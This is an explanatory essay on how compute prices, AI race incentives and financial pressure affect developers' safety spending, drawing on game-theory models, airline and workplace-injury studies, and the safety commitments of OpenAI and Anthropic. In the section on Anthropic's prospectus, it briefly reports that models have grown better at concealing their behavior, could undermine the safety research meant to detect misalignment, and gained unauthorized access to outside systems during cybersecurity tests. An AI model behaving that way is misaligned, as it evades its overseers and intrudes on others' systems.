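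Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, unless someone causes a disaster, in which case every developer loses d. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in another only the winner can.

Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer multiplies its spending on both uses by c. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of:

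c^(α − θβ)

The extra safety compute helps by α, but the extra performance hurts by θβ. Among identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller than that.

In a numerical example, two identical developers have α = β = 0.5, so more expensive compute helps only if θ exceeds 1. Each developer loses as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, and each has an 8% chance of causing one. The price of compute then halves.

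| θ | Each developer's disaster risk if it doubles both uses of compute | Risk after both developers rebalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| 1.0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 8.4% |

The last column gives the model's results at the point where neither developer wants to change its spending. The effect is smaller there because developers move compute toward safety when the danger grows and away from safety when the danger shrinks. In this example, even halving the price changes the risk by less than one percentage point.

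It is unclear which side of the condition frontier AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022, in which larger language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates, as evidence that safety can keep up. But getting a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime is much easier than controlling a system that can do AI research. θ may also rise as models become more capable, in which case cheap compute could help at first and do harm later.

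### Making compute cheaper for one developer

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety without falling behind. A small subsidy may increase the risk, because the developer uses it to improve performance while the race is still close.

If one developer is better at turning compute into performance, which one to subsidize depends on the safety tax. When the tax is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but subsidizing the stronger one pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is better to subsidize the weaker one. When the tax is high, a close race encourages both to neglect safety. Subsidizing the stronger developer is then better, because a wider gap takes some pressure off the leader. At the highest tax levels in the model's example, however, giving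 no subsidy is better still.

Giving cheap chips to the developer that fears a disaster more can also backfire. Its rival may cut safety to keep up, and the more cautious developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. Subsidizing the less cautious developer is sometimes better, because it is under less pressure to cut safety once it is ahead, and its more cautious rival will not give up much safety to catch up.

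Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, so they are patterns and not proofs. The result for large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed. If a better model is worth more money even without a rival, as it is for companies that sell access to their models, a dominant developer would still have a reason to put compute into performance.

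### The distance between leader and follower

In the two-team example of Armstrong and colleagues, a wide gap between the teams is always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that whether a wide gap is safer depends on how badly the follower wants to win and how good its chances are. They modeled two rival states, but the reasoning can apply to companies.

In each period, the players choose whether to use a dangerous technology or wait. Their knowledge grows over time, so a player that waits can later get the same performance at less risk. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a player's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

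A follower that is far behind, or does not much mind losing, waits. If it catches up, it has a reason to use the technology, and the risk rises. But a follower with strong enmity and a reasonable chance of success gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can compete with a safer version, so the risk falls. For some ranges of the other numbers, the gap is more dangerous than a tie when the following product is above a threshold:

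enmity × the chance that the follower's weaker technology has a decisive effect

Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, where the runner most tempted to take a shortcut is slightly behind. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioral evidence for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to whether their opponent had previously played safe. Participants in a game have much less at stake than an AI company, but the result fits the idea that a desperate follower takes more risks better than the idea that only close races are dangerous.

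In a longer race, developers can also respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. In the model, danger begins only when the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it grows as the gap widens.

When the danger is low, both firms race forever. When the danger is high, both are willing to pace themselves, meaning the follower races to catch up while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits. At intermediate levels of danger, either behavior can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

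The firms may tolerate a lot of danger before they prefer pacing. Suppose racing together raises each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the speed at which the firms can race. If any step beyond the safe level brings the same yearly risk of disaster, the firms earn more in the long run by pacing together only if that risk is above:

(1 − 0.5) × 10% = 5% a year

If profits grew by only 4% a year, the cutoff would be 2%. A slump in the profits from better AI could therefore make firms more willing to pace themselves.

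Transparency helps in this model, unlike in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes breaking an unspoken truce more tempting. The Armstrong model has no such truce because everyone chooses only once.

### Are fewer rivals safer?

Recent models reach different conclusions about the number of developers. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumed that the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer. Any developer more careful than that one lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk, so all developers end up equally reckless. The developer that most wants to win determines how reckless they can be.

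Two rivals are then the worst case, as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. With N equal rivals, the gain to each from slightly relaxing its safety restrictions is roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N². This is 0.25 for two rivals and 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to decide a crowded race. A single developer would still be safer than two. If the prize were instead four times as large as the loss from a catastrophe, five rivals would face slightly more pressure than two under Polborn's formula.

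A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by assuming that speed and safety compete for limited resources. In their model, splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and raises the risk of disaster. Past a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to do it more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect it from a disaster that another firm caused.

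More resources for each firm always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at that critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can fund safety as well as capability. Cheap compute would therefore be more dangerous when many firms are competing.

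Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a race among AI labs that divide their compute between customers, safety and capability research. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough, a level Gan calls the hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money received a month later. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. If the labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the hurdle would be 0.25%, because no lab would lose its place by delaying.

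| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two labs race | 53% |
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 81% |
| Three labs race, but the prize's share is 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 49% |
| Three labs follow the common rule | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When Gan used 25% instead, the common rule lowered the risk to about 4%. The first three rows assume that adding labs raises the danger only if the labs also work faster. If each new lab instead brings its own danger, individual labs may race less hard as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

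Developers may also wait to learn about dangers from a rival's experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may hold back for this reason, but that an advantage to being first can cause them to release products too early.

### Gluts, busts and shortages in the models' terms

The following translations are inferences, because these models were designed to study races and not the ups and downs of the compute market.

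| Market state | Closest change in the models | Predicted effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Glut that lowers prices for everyone | Cheaper compute, and possibly more developers | Positive if θ < α/β, negative if θ > α/β; usually worse if new rivals enter |
| Bust that removes weaker rivals | Fewer developers | Usually positive |
| Shortage that favors developers with long contracts | Cheaper compute for some developers, and a wider gap | Positive if rivals give up, negative if they are still close enough to gamble |

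A glut would probably help existing followers more than newcomers, who would lack the best algorithms. If cheap chips helped followers catch up, the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts more danger. In the earlier two-team example, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. Stafford and colleagues would expect less danger if the followers had been desperate.

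The effect of a bust depends on which developers leave the race. By Gan's figures, the risk would fall from 75% to 53% if one of three labs failed. But Polborn's model suggests that losing a careful developer would do little good if the most reckless one survived. A bust may also weaken a lab without closing it. If a shortage of money forced one of Gan's three labs to cut capability research from half of its compute to a tenth, the other two would slow down only slightly and the risk would still be 68%.

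A bust could also change how much winning the race matters to the surviving labs. If investors came to expect a less winner-take-all market, the prize would make up a smaller share of the labs' total value, and the risk would fall. If all AI companies instead lost the same share of their value, the prize's share would stay the same, and so would Gan's hurdle.

Higher interest rates would have the opposite effect, because they make future profits less valuable, so developers lose more by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher discount rate makes racing more likely. In Gan's model, raising the rate from 3% to 9% a year would increase the hurdle from about 8.3% to 9.8%. The increase is modest because most of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize.

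In the 2026 shortage, short contracts cost roughly two to four times as much as five-year ones. This price gap resembles the subsidies that Jensen and colleagues studied, some of which halved one developer's price. Such an advantage might be too small to drive well-funded rivals out of the race, and could instead leave them slightly behind, where Stafford and colleagues expect the most temptation to cut corners.

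### Debt, bankruptcy, fixed payments and regulation

Developers in these models never run out of money, but real ones can, and a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose in a disaster. In the numerical example with θ = 1, halving what both developers would lose in a disaster raises each one's risk of causing one from 8% to 9.6%. Halving the price of compute changes the risk by less, even with θ = 1.5. Financial weakness might therefore matter more than chip prices, though lenders could insist on caution to protect their money.

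Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of developers fixed, so cheap compute cannot attract new ones and expensive compute cannot drive any out of business. Other models compare races with different numbers of developers but do not follow what happens when one fails. A rival might buy the failed developer's chips and hire its researchers, leaving the industry with fewer competitors but almost as much research capacity.

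Fixed payments also weaken the link between the market price and a developer's choices. In a glut, a developer with take-or-pay contracts can use its spare chips at almost no extra cost, however expensive the contracts are. In a shortage, a developer with a cheap contract could sublet its chips at the high market rent, so each chip it uses for safety costs it that rent, the same amount a rival without a contract would pay. The contract makes the developer richer but does not lower the cost of using chips for safety, whereas a subsidy on every chip would.

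Finally, developers in most of these models can choose any level of safety. A legal minimum could change the race for everyone, including a leader that wants to exceed it. Suppose the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, with enmity of 0.5. Without a rule, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 from both, the follower's best possible score is 0.3, so the leader can raise its safety level to almost 0.6 and still win.

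## How financial pressure has affected safety in other industries

Most models of an AI race leave out companies that run short of money. Airlines, factories and carmakers often run short, and regulators have recorded their accidents for decades. But it is hard to tell whether a shortage of money causes accidents. A badly run airline may both lose money and have more accidents, in which case extra money would not make it safer. Accidents also cost money, so they may cause the losses. The most useful studies therefore follow the same company over time, or look for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

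### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of sales) with its accidents the following year, controlling for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected every airline.

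In Rose's data, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This result alone was only borderline statistically significant. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it can't be explained simply by some airlines always having better managers.

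The effect was still modest. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the period regardless of an airline's profits, so one year of general progress improved safety about as much as the typical difference in profit did.

The link also varied with airline size. For the 15 smallest airlines, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14–19% fewer accidents. For the six largest, including American and United, Rose found no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to prove that the groups differed, so she also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that fall short of accidents. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2–3% fewer at medium-sized ones. Rose suggested that the largest airlines had more money to fall back on, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety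 regulator, watched them more closely.

Madsen later found a more complicated pattern among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. They were safest when their profits were either far above or far below their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which profits missed or beat the target, an accident became 7% less likely. Rose's method could not have detected this pattern, because Rose assumed that risk moves in one direction as profits rise. The pattern is possibly due to managers who are just short of a target being able to reach it with a small saving on maintenance, while those far below it cannot. Madsen doubted that anyone makes this choice consciously.

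### Debt and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. The increase lasted at least two years. Injuries did not predict later debt, which is evidence against accidents causing the borrowing.

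Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had but not others. In 2004, the US let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. During the financial crisis, companies whose loans happened to fall due had trouble renewing them. When oil prices rose, oil producers had more money to spend at their other plants, whose own business had not changed.

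| Event | Change in injuries for a typical change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | 8.7% fewer with more cash | In one of two statistical models, the effect was no longer significant when the comparison stayed within industries |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently |
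| Oil prices, 2002–09 | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 oil producers |

Each result is open to doubt, but a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the other two. That makes it harder to explain all three results by a single hidden cause.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite conflicting evidence from an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. They respond that the earlier sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. If they are right, an inspector who checks only for violations could miss this harm.

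The cuts were probably expensive for the companies too. By a rough estimate, each extra injury cost an employer about $99,000 through higher wages, lost working time and other expenses. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies short of cash neglect safety anyway because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. They give the example of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

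Evidence suggests that creditors can encourage such false economies, even though a disaster could cost them their money. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its creditors gain more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that they then press for lower costs, and that employees' safety gets worse.

### Recalls, lost luggage and bankruptcy

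Financial pressure can hurt customers as well as employees. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt recalled products more often and had more severe recalls. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls afterwards, a pattern similar to the one in the injury data.

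*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), a preliminary version of this research, examined 816 US recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and other goods. Moving from low debt (the 10th percentile) to high debt (the 90th) was associated with a 1.28 percentage point increase in the chance of a recall in a given year, compared with an average chance of 6.73%. This figure is a correlation and does not come from the natural experiments in the published version.

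The draft also reports that recalls were more common in industries that a few companies dominated, and the difference was about as large as the one for debt. A bust that removes competitors therefore may not make AI safer. In race models, having fewer rivals is usually safer because the models focus on the rush to win. A company with few rivals may be in less of a hurry, but it also has less reason to fear that unhappy customers will leave.

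Bankruptcy itself may be less dangerous than the months before it. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, tracked mishandled luggage and late flights at US airlines. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress but improved again in bankruptcy, probably because American bankruptcy law suspends most debt payments, which leaves more cash for running the airline. Before bankruptcy, the airline still has to make those payments. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, found that supermarkets with heavy debts ran out of goods more often, apparently because they were saving cash for debt payments.

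A bankrupt airline also has to win back its customers. *Consumer Responses to Corporate Bankruptcy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who knew that an airline was bankrupt were willing to pay 22% less to fly with it. Doubts about the airline's current quality explained a large part of the drop. But passengers notice lost luggage much more easily than poor maintenance, so better service in bankruptcy does not prove that the planes were safer.

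### Why accidents also rise in booms

American metal mines became more dangerous during booms. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied this using swings in world metal prices, which an individual mine can do little to influence. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. But when an event gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable, injuries fell.

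Both results make sense because safety work takes time as well as money. Suppose an inspection closes a mine for a day, requires a crew that costs $50,000, and prevents accidents that would have cost the mine $200,000 on average.

| Situation | Profit lost by closing for a day | Total cost of the inspection | Does the mine inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prices | $100,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
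| High prices | $300,000 | $350,000 | No, because closing costs too much |
| Low prices, with cash available | $20,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Low prices, with no cash or credit | $20,000 | $70,000 | No, because it cannot pay the crew |

A boom gives a mine the money for inspections but makes each hour of lost production more expensive. In the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, the second effect was larger. Oil producers' non-oil plants experienced only the first effect, because high oil prices brought them cash without making their own products more valuable, and their injuries fell.

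Fast growth can add to the danger in another way. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a company expanding quickly may have inexperienced or overworked employees and be short of cash because growth is expensive. They raise this as a possible alternative explanation for their results but did not test it separately.

### What carries over to AI developers

The effect of a cash shortage probably carries over to AI. Like maintenance, testing a model for dangerous abilities costs money now and brings benefits that are uncertain and hard to measure. A developer could do less of it without its customers noticing. The harm might appear late, as it did in the injury data, so a good safety record in the first year of a bust would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. Madsen's result suggests watching developers close to a target, such as a revenue figure promised to investors before a share sale.

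The effect of a boom probably carries over to AI too. When revenue is growing quickly, each week of extra testing delays more income, and chips set aside for safety could be rented out at high prices. The most dangerous combination would be an investment bust during a shortage, when a developer has little cash and still loses a lot by waiting. A developer with plenty of money in a slow market could afford the tests and would lose little by delaying a release.

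Rose's finding about large airlines is harder to apply to AI because its cause is unclear. If large airlines' safety depended less on profits because they had more money, then safety at AI laboratories inside companies like Google should also depend less on profits than safety at developers that rely on investors. If the reason was closer attention from the FAA, being part of a large company would not be enough to protect a laboratory's safety work.

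The percentages from other industries do not apply to AI, because other people would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Financial pressure has affected airline safety even though an airline that crashes a plane loses the aircraft and some of its passengers' trust, and pays more for insurance. AI developers have less at stake relative to the harm they could do.

Limited liability makes this worse, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If an airline's value falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, its owners still bear the whole cost of a $1 billion crash. But if an AI developer worth $500 billion caused a $5 trillion disaster, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, or at most a twentieth if the company's value had first halved.

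A precaution that costs $400 million and lowers the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5 billion to society. To the owners it is worth $500 million before the fall in value and $250 million after it, so they would pay for it only before the fall. A fall in share prices could therefore weaken an AI developer's financial reasons for caution long before it came close to bankruptcy. The people who run the developer would also have a non-financial reason for caution, because they would have to live through the disaster too.

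AI developers also face weaker outside restraints than airlines do. Rose describes how insurers, passengers and employees all had strong reasons to penalize an unsafe airline, and airlines also had to follow detailed federal rules. She found no sign that accidents became more likely after the US removed most economic regulation of airlines in 1978, despite tougher competition, but safety regulation had stayed in place. Her finding is encouraging for AI if governments set and enforce similar minimum standards, but it is little evidence of how competition affects safety without them. Insurers usually base premiums on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on.

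The same gap makes the effect almost impossible to measure. Rose's data covered nearly 1,000 accidents, and her main result was still only borderline. Nobody could detect a 7% change in the risk of an event that has never happened, so researchers would have to rely on smaller, much more common failures. In the 1980s, airlines had almost 30 reported incidents for every accident, and the incidents gave Rose her clearest results.

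Incident reports can mislead, however. The largest airlines in Rose's data reported more incidents when they were more profitable, possibly because careful airlines reported more of what went wrong. An AI developer that publishes fewer incidents after a budget cut may have become safer, or it may have laid off the staff who looked for incidents.

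## How AI developers have treated safety under market pressure

AI developers have no accident statistics comparable to those of airlines, but they have made public promises about safety. Chip shortages and fast-moving rivals have made some of these promises hard to keep. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a safety team and reportedly never delivered it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. Both companies could raise billions of dollars at the time, so a lack of money explains little of what they did.

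### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave the team four years and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Fortune, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips, even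 though the team never came close to using the 20% of compute it had been promised.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and OpenAI's compute then tripled every year, the company would have 2,700 units three years later, and the promised 20 would be 0.7% of the total. It was unclear whether the team would get 20 units every year or 20 spread over four years.

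A shortage of chips probably contributed to the refusals, since H100 rental prices peaked in late 2023. Sutskever had also voted with OpenAI's board in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. The vote may have reduced support for the team and made the refusals more likely.

After OpenAI ended its Superalignment team, it moved some of the work to other teams, so safety research there continued. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much compute any developer now uses for safety, since even Anthropic has published only a snapshot of its allocation. Complete figures would still depend on how safety work is defined, because some work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, makes a product both safer and easier to sell.

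Safety testers can run short of time as well as chips. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week before a planned release. One person who tested GPT-4, an earlier model, had six months and said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. That is plausible, but automated tests are best at finding problems people have already anticipated.

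### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI accounts for competition in its safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards a model needs before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

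The case for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little once the same danger exists elsewhere. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second such model adds little risk. The argument is much weaker for systems that might escape human control, because each can fail on its own. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the total risk from 5% to almost 10%.

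The clause also means that one company's carelessness can lead a more careful company to lower its standards. A glut could make this more likely, since cheap chips would help more developers train dangerous models. OpenAI could then relax its requirements even if it faced no financial pressure itself.

Anthropic started with a stricter rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes this as the only commitment in the policy that bound the company. That version already made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A 2024 revision also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach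 the same dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists its replacements, including regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and safety goals that Anthropic itself calls nonbinding. Anthropic also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was material.

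Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by Anthropic alone would leave the most capable models in the hands of companies that might care less about safety. But if several developers are close together, none can be sure it is ahead. If every company adopted Anthropic's two conditions, they might all see a serious danger and keep going.

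Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, up from around $4 billion when it made the pledge. Plentiful funding did not prevent this, and may have made the pledge harder to keep, because a company growing that fast loses more by stopping. American metal mines had a similar problem when high metal prices made each hour of lost production more expensive.

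Also in February 2026, Anthropic accepted a large commercial risk rather than relax a different safety rule. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

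These decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic fears falling behind its competitors more than losing a customer. If it refuses a government contract, it loses revenue but can still train the best model it knows how to build. During a long pause, it could lose revenue and also be unable to train that model. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a departing employee, considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors advance.

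### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe these pressures to investors before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's prospectus runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with about 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some people inside the company share this concern.

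Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at concealing their behavior, which may make their alignment harder to measure. Four of them had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

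Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, Nolan reports. A developer that cannot buy such cover will not see its premiums rise when it is unsafe, as airlines did.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list does not mean that Anthropic expects everything on it to happen. But the warnings are more informative than an essay or an interview, because a company can be liable for hiding a known danger from investors. Going public may therefore make a developer more candid about its risks, though it also adds pressure to grow.

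On November 2, while the share sale was under way, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reported. Meeting that definition triggers extra safety rules. In an amendment on November 10, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic could probably have argued for waiting until after the sale, so this is modest evidence that a coming share sale does not always delay bad news.

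Anthropic said less about what it would sacrifice for safety. It acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than it can develop matching safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other developers do, but it wants any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

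New shareholders have little power to push Anthropic toward more risk. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally chooses a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

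However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure also doesn't stop a cloud company from suing Anthropic over unpaid bills, though it leaves shareholders who want faster growth able only to complain.

### What a six-month pause would cost

Take-or-pay commitments can make a pause much more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $90 billion a year, pays $60 billion for compute and spends $20 billion on everything else. Half of its compute serves users, and half goes to research and training.

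The developer then stops all work on more capable models for six months but keeps selling the ones it has. Rivals release better models in the meantime, so its revenue is a fifth lower than it would have been, and it needs a fifth fewer chips to serve its users. That leaves $18 billion of compute with no commercial use, $15 billion of it from research and training and $3 billion from serving users. The table shows its finances over the six months, in billions of dollars.

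| Situation | Income | Compute | Other costs | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 45 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Pause; developer can cancel spare compute | 36 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Pause; take-or-pay, no income from spare chips | 36 | 30 | 10 | −4 |
| Pause; take-or-pay, spare chips sublet at half the contract price | 45 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Pause; take-or-pay, spare chips sublet at 1.5 times the contract price | 63 | 30 | 10 | 23 |

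A developer that pauses for six months and can cancel its spare compute ends up $9 billion better off than if it had carried on, because it saves more on compute than it loses in sales. If it has a take-or-pay contract and no one to rent the spare compute, it ends up $9 billion worse off, which makes the pause $18 billion more expensive than it would be without the contract.

A developer that pauses still owes its fixed payments for compute. If its contracts allow subletting, it can recover more of this money when market rents are high, so fixed payments are a stronger reason not to pause in a glut than in a shortage.

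Subletting the chips could also defeat the purpose of the pause, since the most eager tenants might be rivals who want to train their own models. The developer could instead give the chips to its safety researchers at almost no extra cost.

The worst shortfall could come after work resumes. Suppose the developer had committed to pay $100 billion a year from then on because it expected annual revenue to reach $150 billion. At that revenue, it would have $15 billion left after costs over the next six months. If revenue has only returned to its old rate of $90 billion a year, it will be $15 billion short instead.

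A rich company can absorb the loss from a pause. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before it sold shares, almost twice what it needed to pay the compute commitments due over the following year, even with no revenue. For now, fear of losing its lead is probably a bigger obstacle to a long pause than its bills. That could change later in the decade as its yearly payments rise. Mills also reports that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to compute. For a developer with little cash, a pause could then put the company itself at risk.

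Short pauses are much cheaper than long ones. Two weeks of Anthropic's compute commitments come to about $2.7 billion, and during its 14-day waiting period in late 2026 it could use most of those chips to serve users or do other research. Anthropic decided to pause training at that time, which also shows that a company can still pause after dropping a pledge to do so.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day, 1,134 people signed it, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. A copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 people, almost a quarter, signed anonymously.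 They may have worried about what employers or colleagues would think, although senior executives had signed too.

The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The tools would have to work across borders, so they also urged the government to support an international framework.

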